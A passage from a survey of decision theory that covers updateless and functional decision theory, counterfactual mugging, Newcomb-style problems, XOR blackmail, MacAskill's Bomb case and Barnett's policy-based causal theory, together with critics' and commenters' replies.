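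The result shows that the program works but gives little evidence about which decision theory is right. The researchers gave the agent the prizes, the predictor's accuracy and the formula for its predictions, so the agent had nothing to learn. It also had no uncertainty about its situation, so the worst-case part of infra-Bayesianism made no difference. Any program that maximized this formula would have done the same. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they do not report running a causal or evidential agent on this problem, and they acknowledge that evidential agents also take one box. A two-boxer would object to the formula because it lets the contents of box 2 vary with the policy being evaluated.

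### Why pay once the coin has landed?

Many readers' first reaction to counterfactual mugging was that nobody should pay. You know that the coin landed tails, so the $4,950 average includes an outcome that you know didn't happen, and paying does no good to you or anyone else. A critic can add, as Parfit did about his desert example, that being disposed to pay may be useful even if paying isn't rational.

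A comment on Nesov's post describes the other outcome, in which the coin lands heads and Omega says it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that sort of person pays when the coin lands tails. This explains why payers do well on average, which the critic never denied.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, objects that the standard theories are inconsistent over time. Causal and evidential agents would agree to the deal if asked beforehand, but they refuse once the coin has landed tails. They therefore have an incentive to change their own decision procedure, which the page describes as risky for an artificial agent. This is a good reason to build an agent that pays, but a less persuasive reason for a person to pay if she has already seen the coin and never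 committed herself. Even under resolute choice, she should refuse, because she has no earlier plan to carry out.

In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterward gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other outcome. People who would pay on either outcome are certain to gain $9,900, so none of them ends up on a losing side, and people who would always refuse get nothing. But if you know that you would decide the same way on heads and on tails, paying is evidence that you will get the reward, so the evidential formula also recommends it. Omega could weaken that evidence by asking for $200 on tails, since somebody who pays $100 might refuse to pay $200. People who would pay either amount still gain at least $9,800. This supports choosing by policy more strongly than Nesov's original case does, although a critic can agree to pay here and still refuse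 in Nesov's case, where the reward was available only on heads.

Another defense makes the answer depend partly on the agent's values. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that your decision affects a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, and that learning which one you are in doesn't change the weights. Dai's formula allows this, because its weights can express how much the agent cares about each world program. He also suggested giving weight to every mathematical structure, in case they all exist, as the physicist Max Tegmark proposed. An agent who cares equally about both universes should pay. But Nesov designed the case so that almost nobody receives the $10,000, and most people care about that money only if somebody receives it.

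*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives up the claim that decision theory alone requires payment. It describes paying as something like cooperating with your past self, which is a separate reason for the same acts. This view is easier to believe, since people do feel bound by what they would have promised. But it also concedes much of the critic's case, because someone who refuses to pay may then be a bad partner to her past self without being mistaken about what is best for her now.

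### Which earlier credences?

Even people who would pay must decide which of their past credences to use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. The natural answer is that they are your credences just before the toss. With an earlier credence h in heads, the paying policy is better when 10,000h is more than 100(1 − h), so h only needs to be above 1/101. But if you had once been almost certain, for bad reasons, that the coin would land tails, you would refuse if you used your credences from that time.

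An agent that evaluates its policy from an even earlier point must also consider other predictors it might meet. A comment on Nesov's post describes "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Being disposed to pay is worth 4,950(1 − p), and being disposed to refuse is worth 10,000p, so paying is the better policy only when p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. Once Omega has appeared, you know that you aren't meeting No-mega, but an updateless agent still includes No-mega in the calculation.

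Some commenters thought it absurd to go back to the credences you had before you knew which predictor you would meet. A defender replied that meeting Omega was always more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega was also watching, so No-mega shouldn't affect the decision much. That may be right, but it depends on which strange beings are likely, and the theory has no method for judging that. Meacham's cohesive decision theory had the same problem with initial credences.

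"Go back to before the observation" doesn't identify a single standpoint, even for an artificial agent, which seems to have a natural starting point in its programmer's beliefs. A comment on Dai's first post proposes that such an agent should do whatever its creator would have wanted, as if she had written down the best output for every possible input. But the programmer and the program can disagree. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, the predictor fills the box by running a randomly chosen program, and your program may discover that the chosen program was itself. From its own point of view, it should then take one box, because its output also determines the prediction. The programmer, however, knows that the random choice doesn't depend on what she writes, and she does better with a program that always takes both boxes.

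### Updateless about mathematics

Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails and even as heads. Before you calculate the digit, you might give each possibility credence 0.5, so paying on odd again has an expected value of $4,950. But if the digit is odd, the even case was never possible, because it would be a mathematical contradiction.

An agent that hears about the deal before it knows the digit has the same reason to commit as it would before a coin toss. If it already knows the digit, the reason is much less clear. On one view, two agents who would share gains that depend on a coin toss shouldn't share gains that depend on a digit both can calculate, because both know which of them has nothing to offer. But then the agent's choice depends on whether it heard about the deal or calculated the digit first, and updateless decision theory was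 supposed to remove that sort of dependence.

The alternative is to choose by credences from before the calculation. The agent then has to decide which mathematical knowledge to set aside. It can't set aside all of it, because it needs mathematics to work out which policy is best. But the longer it thinks about the policies, the more it learns about the facts it was meant to ignore. There is no generally accepted account of where it should stop.

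### The agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher found a version of Newcomb's problem in which this difficulty costs the agent the million. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without simulating the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory and is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full.

The agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction. It then no longer regards the prediction as depending on its own output, so it takes both boxes, which gets it $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor understands agents well enough to foresee this, and leaves box 2 empty. An agent too weak to run the simulation could have taken one box and got the million.

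*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem using two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and does the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box 2 only if it can prove that the agent takes one box.

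| The agent uses | The predictor uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs of limited length | Peano arithmetic | one box, $1,000,000 |
| Peano arithmetic | ZFC, proofs of limited length | both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent trusts the predictor's axioms but can't run through its whole search. The agent proves that it takes one box if and only if the predictor can prove that it does. Taking one box therefore yields the million, so the agent takes one box. In the second case, the agent has time to complete the predictor's limited search. If the search shows that box 2 is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the search shows that box 2 is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and can't prove that any choice yields more. The agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove that too.

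A commenter on the post points out that the agent in the second case can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have some excuse for taking both boxes. The commenter still finds the reasoning worrying, and Drescher's informal version doesn't depend on axioms.

Some LessWrong contributors suggested that the agent should notice that thinking for too long leads to $1,000, and act on a shorter proof instead. Agents in the formal versions of the theory at the time could reach that conclusion but had no way to act on it. Another approach is to treat the result of the simulation as an observation, like the sight of money in a transparent box. An agent with the policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows" would then get the million. But the agent would have to choose this policy using the credences it had before the simulation, and so be updateless about a mathematical fact.

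The problem also arises in bargaining. Two players each write down an amount, and each gets what she wrote unless the total is more than $10, when both get nothing. If one player always writes $9, an agent that simulates her and then chooses its best reply will write $1. The simpler player gets nine times as much, and she can predict this result if she knows that her opponent reasons this way.

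## 2017–2026: functional decision theory and dependence through shared computation

An updateless agent has to work out what would happen if its program returned each possible output. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built functional decision theory around that question. They treat a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and tell the agent to ask which output would have the best results. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

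### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, like Yudkowsky's pair on Mars and Venus. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function. Correlation alone isn't enough. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on anything they share, and the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if a clerk copies down the Paris calculator's answer, what the clerk writes depends causally on that answer and would have been different if the answer had been different.

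Under functional decision theory, as under timeless decision theory, you should take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor models your reasoning, and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the gene doesn't.

Let x be everything the agent has observed, and let f(x) be the output of her decision function when x is the input. All three theories average the utilities of the outcomes, but they use different probabilities:

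| Theory | Weight of outcome O in the score of act a |
|---|---|
| Evidential | P(O given act = a and x) |
| Causal | P(O given do(act = a) and x) |
| Functional | P(O given do(f(x) = a)) |

Evidential and causal agents condition on their observation x and then compare their options. For a functional agent, x only determines which node she sets. If she sees a million in a transparent box, she sets the output of her function for the input "full". The predictor has already worked out that output, so if she sets it to "both boxes", the box was probably empty and she probably never saw a million in it. She gives each option the same score as an updateless agent would, so she takes one box. Under timeless decision theory, by contrast, an agent who had seen a coin toss held its result fixed. In the version of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole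 policy, but they think this makes a difference only in problems with several agents.

### Death in Damascus, with a coin and a mountain

Levinstein and Soares use a version of Death in Damascus in which Death always predicts correctly where the agent will be. Surviving is worth $1,000 to the agent, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If a causal agent deliberates to equilibrium, as Joyce recommends, her credence that she will stay settles at 0.5005, where both options have an expected value of $499.50. Joyce then permits her to flee, although she would spend a dollar and still die. In the functional agent's graph, arrows run from her decision function to both her act and Death's prediction, so she expects to die either way. She stays because staying has an expected value of $0 and fleeing has one of −$1.

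In a variation by Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and a seller offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that would give her an even chance of surviving. By the causal formula, the coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. But her credences that Death is in Damascus and that he is in Aleppo add up to 1, so at least one of staying and fleeing always scores 500 or more. The causal agent therefore refuses the coin, although she is certain that she will die without it. The functional agent compares 499 for the coin with 0 for staying or fleeing, and buys it.

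In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that most causal theorists wouldn't agree that their theory gets this case wrong. Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin, so they add a case with a third option, climbing Mount Olympus. Someone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which makes dying on the mountain worth 500 after the cost of the climb:

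| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to Aleppo, so every standard version of causal decision theory rules out climbing. But Death will be wherever you go, so climbing gets you 500 and the other options get you nothing. Functional and evidential agents both climb, so these cases don't favor the functional theory over the evidential one.

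### XOR blackmail

The problem that separates those two theories takes its name from the logician's "xor", meaning "exactly one of the two". You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- You don't have termites, and you will pay when you get the letter.
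- You have termites, and you won't pay when you get the letter.

The letter explains all this. Once it arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that you have no termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that you do. An evidential agent therefore expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays.

But the termites were there, or not, before the predictor wrote to you. Whether you would pay affects only when you get a letter. Suppose your credence in termites was 0.01 before the letter came:

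| | Termites | No termites | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| You would refuse | letter, lose $1,000,000 | no letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

The functional agent refuses, because her function's output has no effect on the termites. (Levinstein and Soares subtract the $1,000 from the payer's score even when no letter comes, so their margin is $1,000 instead of $990.) The causal agent refuses too, because paying costs $1,000 and doesn't get rid of any termites.

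An evidential theorist can point out that among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if you count everybody who hears the rumor, including people who never get a letter. The functional theory uses this wider comparison because it doesn't condition on the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither the tickle defense nor Jeffrey's ratifiability test would stop an evidential agent from paying. The tickle defense works on correlations that come from a common cause, but this one comes from observing a common effect, the letter, which depends on both the termites and the predicted act. They are right about ratifiability if the predictor foresees slips between decision and act, as an infallible one would. If the predictor knew only the agent's decision, paying would fail Jeffrey's test, because an agent who had decided to pay and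 then got the letter could infer that her house was sound and would do better to keep her $1,000.

### Where the arrows go

When nobody predicts the agent's choice, it is often less clear what depends on the agent's function. In Egan's problem, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. The graph then has an arrow from Paul's function to his being a psychopath, and on functional decision theory he shouldn't press the button. They acknowledge that there are other ways to draw the graph.

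They draw a different kind of graph for Joyce's Murder Lesion problem, in which you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0.

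The lesion can't have an arrow to f(x), because no brain injury can change the output of a mathematical function. It must instead affect whether people *follow* the function. In the version Levinstein and Soares work out, those who follow it are as likely as anybody else to have the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the functional agent shoots. In the original problem, though, two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and shooters average about −16.7. Levinstein and Soares say that shooters do worse only because of factors outside the function's control. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that showing that people who make a choice do badly on average isn't enough to refute the choice.

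### What if the function had a different output?

If your function outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6,288 and 1,048 necessarily add up to 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, functional decision theory therefore needs a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible.

On the usual account, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, a conditional is true if its "then" part is true in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part is true. If the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true whatever its "then" part is. So if an agent's function can't output "both boxes", the conditionals "if my function output 'both boxes', box 2 would be empty" and "if my function output 'both boxes', box 2 would be full" are both true, and the agent can't use them to calculate an expected utility.

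Schwarz reaches the same problem through mathematical proofs. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard, if the function had a different output, box 2 would contain a round square. Schwarz also doubts that credences under such a supposition can obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that her function doesn't have the supposed output. She would then be certain of the premises of a valid proof but not of its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers their theory, but that theorem requires coherent credences.

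Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, although nobody knows whether that is possible. An agent who hasn't yet worked out her choice is in a similar position. But they also want an agent who *knows* that she takes one box to be able to say that if she had taken both, the box would probably have been empty. The comparison with mathematicians doesn't help there, because she already knows what she chooses. The philosopher William MacAskill adds in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a world where 6,288 and 1,048 had a different sum would presumably have very different laws of physics, and perhaps no atoms, so it isn't a world that anyone choosing between boxes wants to consider.

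For now, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory needs someone to supply a graph of what depends on the function. They say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Levinstein and Soares also concede that the theory needs a fuller account of counterpossibles, and of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together. The arrow from your function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem is therefore an assumption, although it is the main thing a two-boxer would dispute.

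In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski replied that causal theorists also start with a graph they have been given. This is true, but researchers have methods for testing causal graphs. Demski admitted that lacking an account of counterpossibles would seem damning if another approach didn't need one. He argued that every approach does, because physics is mathematics, but withdrew that argument after a reader pointed out that one can suppose that a physical system is in a different state without contradicting any mathematics. He also mentioned simplified models in which what the agent can prove determines which outcomes count as possible. These models work for the simple agents they describe but don't yet give a general account.

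Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, that the agent supposes she uses a different function. They object that she would also have to suppose that everyone who predicted her actual function had predicted the other function's output, which brings back the impossibility. That objection is weak if the predictor examined her, because someone examining a different kind of agent would make a different prediction. It is stronger for twins in separate rooms, because her twin might still have been the same if she had been a different kind of person.

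Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse causal theorists of imagining something impossible when they suppose that an agent's act changes while the output of the agent's decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. When he considers an agent taking one box, he imagines that the agent's decision-making leads to that choice, which is possible.

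### A dollar for the blackmailer, a life for the father

Schwarz calls some of functional decision theory's recommendations "insane". In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts very reliably who will pay, and you will never face a similar situation again. He thinks you should obviously pay. The theory says you shouldn't, because people who wouldn't pay rarely receive such demands, but Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once you have received one.

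In 2022, a commenter named James replied that the theory does recommend paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a larger demand, in which refusing costs $1,000,000, paying costs $1,000, and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, they lose an average of $900, so refusing is better. Above 0.1%, paying is better. For a demand of $1, the cutoff would be one mistake in a million. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate, but in some cases below the cutoff the theory still recommends losing everything to save a dollar.

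Another commenter, D, offered a more ordinary case. Alice paid Fred $20 for walking her dog, and now she wants $9 back. She can't harm him if he refuses. But she convinces him that, on the day she paid him, she had worked out that functional decision theory would tell him to return the $9, and that this had put her in a good mood. Schwarz adds that she would otherwise have paid him only $10. If Fred follows functional decision theory, he compares keeping $11 with having received $10, and returns the $9, even though he already has the full $20.

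Schwarz's Procreation case involves no blackmailer or predictor. You are sure that having children would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you might never have existed. Suppose never existing is worth 0 to you, a miserable life 60 and a good life 100. If your credence that your father chose as the theory recommends is r, having children scores 60 and not having them scores 100(1 − r), so functional decision theory recommends having children whenever r is above 0.4. An agent who follows causal decision theory doesn't have children, because they already exist whatever they choose, and has a good life.

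James answered that your father can't have faced the same choice, since the story gives no reason to think that his own existence depended on it. Schwarz replied that you only need reason to believe that he did. A third commenter called the comparison unfair, because a functional agent's existence depends on what the theory recommends and a causal agent's doesn't. Lewis defended two-boxers in a similar way, saying that they and one-boxers don't face the same problem. A defender of functional decision theory who uses this reply weakens the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxing.

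### The bomb in the box

MacAskill's best-known counterexample is Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

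According to MacAskill, the theory recommends taking Left. If your function output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output it too, and there would have been no bomb. Someone disposed to take Left dies in one in a trillion trillion cases, while someone disposed to take Right nearly always pays $100, so Left scores higher unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that if you know exactly what each option will get you, you should choose the one that gets you most.

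Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs would also stop you from paying the driver in Parfit's desert, and from keeping any promise that had become inconvenient. Demski compared the person facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back her bet, the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Parfit could agree that the comparison supports being disposed to take Left, but it doesn't give the person a reason to take Left once she knows the bomb is there.

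Others questioned the example. One commenter noted that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, although they run greater risks every day. Replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine would make the case less vivid and avoid this bias, but taking Left would still mean choosing a certain loss of $1,000 over a certain loss of $100.

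Another commenter thought the answer depended on what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, the predictor learned nothing about what you do when you see one, so you should take Right. If she did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A simulation could take Left without losing anything herself and save the real person $100, but somebody who cares only about herself should still take Right in case she is real. Updateless decision theory can't represent this selfishness, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world that don't specify which person is *her*.

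### Which predictors count?

According to Levinstein and Soares, Death's prediction depends on your decision function even if he only looks you up in an appointment book, provided the book is reliable. But they consider another predictor who relies on eye color, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. An agent with blue eyes who follows functional decision theory takes both, because her decision function has no effect on the prediction. So a predictor's good record isn't enough to justify taking one box, and the agent also needs to know something about how the predictor achieved it.

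MacAskill argues that most predictions resemble the one based on eye color. Somebody might predict your choice from whether you are Scottish or English, your past behavior, or the fact that box 1 is your favorite color. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the motivation for the theory. Most defenders accept this result. If the predictor fills the box for Scots and leaves it empty for the English, an English person can't get the million by taking one box.

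Demski thinks some such cases are mixed. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children that influenced how they think about the boxes. If you are one of them and your function had produced a different output, theirs might have too, but 10% may be too few to change what the predictor expects of Scots. This approach is sensible, but it again requires someone to say how much would have been different.

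MacAskill also objects that the theory's advice can change suddenly. Suppose a physical process, like the gene in the smoking lesion problem, both inclines people to take one box and puts the money in that box. A functional agent takes both boxes. But if someone observes the process, works out what the agent will do, and fills the box accordingly, the agent takes only one. We can get from the second case back to the first through a series of observers who each understand slightly less of what they are doing, and at some point in the series a tiny difference changes the advice.

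The defenders answered that every decision theory allows sudden changes. If a hotel gradually raises its price, you eventually switch to another. But at that point you hardly care which hotel you stay in, whereas in MacAskill's series taking both boxes could go from $1,000 better to $979,000 worse in a single step. A functional agent can avoid such a jump if she is unsure whether the observer's prediction depends on her function. She then switches when her credence that it does is about 0.001, like someone unsure whether her choice is an intervention, and near that point the two options score almost the same. This helps only if there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on her function.

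### Which function does a calculator compute?

MacAskill argues that which function a physical process computes depends on how people interpret it. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If "−" means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum. If the convention is reversed, it computes the same sum as ours and only writes the answer differently. The physical process is identical in both cases. If he is right, whether a predictor's simulation computes *your* function also depends on interpretation, and so does the number of boxes you should take.

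One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and that this is all the theory needs. A simulation of you that outputs "deux boîtes" still matches your output of "two boxes". This reply deals with the objection about the minus sign, but it makes another of MacAskill's worries harder to answer. If states can be matched up freely enough, many physical systems correspond to many functions. Part of the American economy might correspond to your decision function, and you would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever you imagined choosing differently.

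Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches, and calls the lack of such an account a big challenge. He would want one anyway, because he thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it. This view gives him a reason to look for a fact about which function a system computes, but it isn't evidence that such a fact exists. Someone who rejects his view of the mind could decline to look and still use the causal and evidential formulas, which don't refer to the function a system computes.

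## 2018–2026: how the newer theories compare with the older ones

Functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in two ways. Its agents choose a rule for acting instead of a single act, and they consider logical links as well as causal ones. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two changes to show what each contributes.

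### A node for the decision rule

A *mechanised causal graph* has two nodes for each variable. One is the variable itself, such as the act or the prediction. The other is its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's *decision rule*. Newcomb's problem then has two chains:

- decision rule → act → winnings
- decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → winnings

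An agent can score an option by conditioning on it, by intervening on it in a graph of physical causes, or by intervening on it in a graph that also has logical arrows. The option can be an act, in which case she takes her observations as given, or a decision rule, in which case she sets them aside. This makes six theories:

| Theory | How it scores an option | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
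|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | conditions on the act and her observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | do(act), given her observations | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updating functional | do(act), given her observations, with logical arrows | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | conditions on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | do(rule) | one box | one box | defect |
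| Functional | do(rule), with logical arrows | one box | one box | cooperate |

The updateless causal agent takes one box because the predictor responds to her decision rule, so an ordinary causal arrow leads from the rule to the prediction. Her twin doesn't respond to her rule. The two of them run the same source code on separate machines:

- source code → your rule → your act
- source code → twin's rule → twin's act

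Changing your rule changes the program in your machine but doesn't affect the other machine, so defecting is still better. An agent using functional decision theory instead imagines the source code giving a different result wherever it runs. In that case, both machines change, so she cooperates. Choosing a rule is enough to get the million, but cooperating with the twin also requires the arrows that represent logical dependence.

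The word "updateless" here covers both choosing a rule and ignoring observations. In Newcomb's original problem, choosing a rule matters even if the agent still updates on what she sees, though MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem where this is so. The agent observes nothing relevant, so a causal agent's switch from two boxes to one comes entirely from choosing a rule. A causal agent who chose a rule but kept updating would take one box when box 2 is closed and both when she can see the million.

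Decision rules also help define the transparent problem properly. Suppose the predictor fills box 2 if and only if it predicts that you will take one box, and your rule is to take one box only when the million isn't there. Every prediction about you will be wrong, so the predictor can't be reliable. Meacham avoids this by ruling out such rules. MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor predict what you would do if you saw the million. That depends only on your rule, so the graph has no loop.

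Two pairs of rows in the table have matching verdicts. The evidential theory and the updating functional one differ on XOR blackmail, where only the evidential theory recommends paying. The updateless evidential theory seems to disagree with the functional theory only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it is probably an adequate substitute for the functional theory.

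The substitute has an advantage, because anyone could in principle collect the data it needs by watching similar agents. The causal theory requires an experimenter to assign acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, and the updateless causal theory requires her to assign decision rules at random. Nobody yet knows what experiment would supply the data for the functional theory.

Some theories are hard to place in this scheme. Dai meant his updateless theory to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues group it with the functional theory because the two seem to count the same links. They know of no earlier version of the updating functional theory, though they see a similarity to Spohn's theory. Yudkowsky's timeless theory is also similar to it, except that its agents are supposed to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

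### Did the older theories get there first?

According to *Updateless decision theory and logical decision theory*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, McClennen's resolute choice seems to have anticipated the key idea of updateless decision theory, and Spohn's causal theory seems to have anticipated the key idea of logical decision theory. Logical decision theory is a general name for theories, such as timeless and functional decision theory, in which a choice determines the output of a computation. If the comment is right, the older and newer theories should agree on hard cases as well as on Newcomb's problem.

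McClennen's resolute choice and updateless decision theory can give different answers in counterfactual mugging. A resolute chooser pays only if she heard about the deal before Omega tossed the coin and planned to pay, whereas an updateless agent pays even without such a plan.

McClennen therefore anticipated the idea of carrying out a plan that no longer looks best, but not the idea of being bound by a plan you never made. Meacham's cohesive theory is much closer to updateless decision theory. It has both ideas and also relies on initial credences, and it lacks only the logical links.

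The older and newer theories disagree about Newcomb's problem when the prediction was made before the agent existed. McClennen's and Spohn's theories both recommend taking two boxes, because no resolution or decision by the agent could have caused the prediction. Updateless and functional decision theory recommend taking one, provided that the prediction depends on what the agent's program would do.

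The best case for Spohn as a forerunner is that he was defending cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 2003, seven years before Yudkowsky's paper. His "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction also resembles a step MacDermott and colleagues take to get the updating functional theory. They reverse the arrow between the decision rule and the act, so that choosing an act settles which rule the agent has.

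But Spohn relies on a common cause to link the players. Suppose engineers on two planets that have never been in contact write the same program, and the two programs then play a prisoner's dilemma. The programs' choices have no relevant common cause, so Spohn's account gives them no reason to cooperate. An agent who follows functional decision theory and knows that the programs match cooperates, because the theory treats this case like a prisoner's dilemma between twins.

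Spohn anticipated the structure of the newer graphs, in which something that affects the act also affects the prediction, but he didn't anticipate replacing that physical cause with a logical fact. Dai has similarly defended the originality of his theory, accepting that its parts have academic counterparts but saying that nobody had combined updatelessness with logical links.

### Barnett's policy node

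Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, tries to get most of the newer theories' results from physical causes alone. His *policy-based causal decision theory* scores an act A by

U(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O given do(policy = A)) · u(O)

Here "policy = A" means being the kind of agent who does A in this problem. For Barnett, a policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding, so it has a date. For an artificial agent, that is her original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on paper.

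Timing matters in a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays her $100. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she obtains the code, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays.

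If p is the probability of blackmail, an ordinary causal agent expects to lose $150p if it rewrites itself and $100p if it doesn't. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher can see that it will pay. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a causal agent that chose policies would make the same mistake, because the researcher already has her copy. Barnett replies that the copy came from the original code, which is the policy, so setting the policy to "refuse" prevents the blackmail.

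Barnett uses two stories to show when identical programs should cooperate:

| What a professor writes on a whiteboard | What two students do | Policy node | Barnett's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact decision algorithm | Each builds an agent that follows it | The writing on the board | cooperates |
| "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory" | Each happens to build the same agent | One student's design | defects |

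In the first story, the writing causes both agents' acts, so setting the writing changes both acts. In the second, one student's design has no effect on the other's.

The first story also shows that what the updateless causal theory recommends for twins depends on where one puts the decision rule. MacDermott and colleagues put it in each machine, after the source code, and their agent defects, while Barnett puts it in the source code itself, and his agent cooperates without any logical arrows.

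In the second story, with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two functional agents would get 2 each and two of Barnett's agents would get 1 each. Barnett can answer that the programs match only by accident, since the students might have chosen different theories. But his own account sets an awkward boundary on what an agent controls. It says that she controls what a professor wrote before she was born, but not the professor or the early universe, because neither implements her policy. He admits that, in the smoking lesion problem, the line between an influence on the policy and part of the policy looks "worryingly arbitrary". If the lesion counted as part of the policy, his agent would give up smoking to avoid having it.

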